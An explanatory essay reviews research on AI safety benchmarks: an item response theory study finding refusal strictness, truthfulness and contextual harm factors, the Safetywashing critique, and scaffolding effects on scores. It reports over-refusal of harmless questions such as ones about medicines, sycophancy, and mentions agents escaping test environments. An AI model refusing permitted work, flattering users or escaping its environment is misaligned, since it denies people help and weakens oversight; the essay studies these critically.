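A benchmark can cover many harms but measure only a few kinds of behaviour. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Two of the four researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Item response theory comes from human testing. It treats each question as having a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. For a model with ability θ, the chance of a safe answer is:

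1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to 88% for a question with a discrimination of 2, but only to 62% for one with a discrimination of 0.5. The second question is therefore much less useful for telling models apart.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for patterns across the 134 models with complete results. If the benchmarks all measured one thing called safety, a single factor should have explained most of the differences between models. It explained 47%. Three factors explained 77%:

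- **Refusal strictness:** Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard.
- **Truthfulness:** This was almost unrelated to strictness.
- **Contextual harm:** This factor combined a set of harmful requests with a test on health, and was moderately related to strictness.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench results had a correlation of 0.89, so averaging them mostly counts the same behaviour twice. Averaging also rewards a developer for making a model refuse too much. If a stricter model gains 10 points on each of three harmful-request benchmarks, loses 20 on OR-Bench-Hard and scores the same on four others, its average rises by 1.25 points, even though it refuses harmless questions, such as ones about medicines, much more often.

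When a benchmark uses refusal counts to measure dozens of harms, much of the difference between models may come from how readily they refuse. The three factors also don't cover all of AI safety, because none of the eight benchmarks tests for unequal treatment of job applicants or for an agent that escapes its test environment. The factor labels are uncertain, since the truthfulness factor includes Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. The researchers also say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

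Scores for two harms can also be highly correlated when models do much worse on one than the other. For example, if the models that are best at refusing to spread misinformation are also the best at protecting privacy, the two scores will be correlated even if every model is bad at privacy. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports average scores of 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras works for a company that sells such tests and used only 25 prompts per subject, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Testers still need separate results for each harm, even when one factor explains much of the ranking.

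In the study, three fixed tests of 25 questions each estimated the three factors using under 2% of the suite. For some individual benchmarks, about ten questions were enough if a program chose each one based on the model's earlier answers. Adding another refusal benchmark therefore needn't take much time or money, which weakens the dilution argument for tests of this kind. However, ten questions can estimate an overall score and still miss a rare failure on one kind of weapon.

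### Safety scores and general ability

An older criticism is that some safety benchmarks measure only how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a general capability score, then checked how closely models' safety results followed that score.

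For chat models, the correlation with general capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues classed as measures of alignment with human preferences. The average correlation between capability tests was 67.5%, so these supposed safety tests looked much like capability tests. The researchers proposed limiting AI safety research to goals that can be separated from general capability by this kind of measurement.

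That rule is useful for judging whether a safety team has accomplished anything, but it is a poor definition of safety. If smarter models make fewer dangerous medical mistakes, patients are safer, even though the developer did no special safety work. The two benchmarks are also easy to criticize, since people prefer answers from a more capable chatbot.

The 2026 item response study partly changes this picture, although its researchers didn't compare safety with capability. Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. General capability doesn't easily explain this, since a more capable model should be better at telling them apart. Strictness looks more like a choice developers make. Refusal scores may therefore be less vulnerable to safetywashing than MT-Bench was, but they may reward excessive caution.

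### The same model, a different score

The way testers ask a question can matter as much as which model they test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that companies put around a model to build an AI agent.

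In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 percentage points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so these differences reflect the change in scoring method as well as the change in format. Still, a lead of two or three points on a composite score means little if a different format could move the score by more than that.

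Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. A third, which splits a task among several copies of a model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3. The software usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the task, so the copies answered a different kind of question. The average again hid large differences between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this scaffold, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

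Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite of the four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plausible range ran from 0 to 0.88, so the composite could be almost worthless or quite reliable. He concludes that nobody should use such a number to decide whether to release a model. His tests covered only four fairly mild problems, and he built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, so another team should repeat the work. Until then, his results are another reason to assess each use of a model separately, as Khlaaf recommends.
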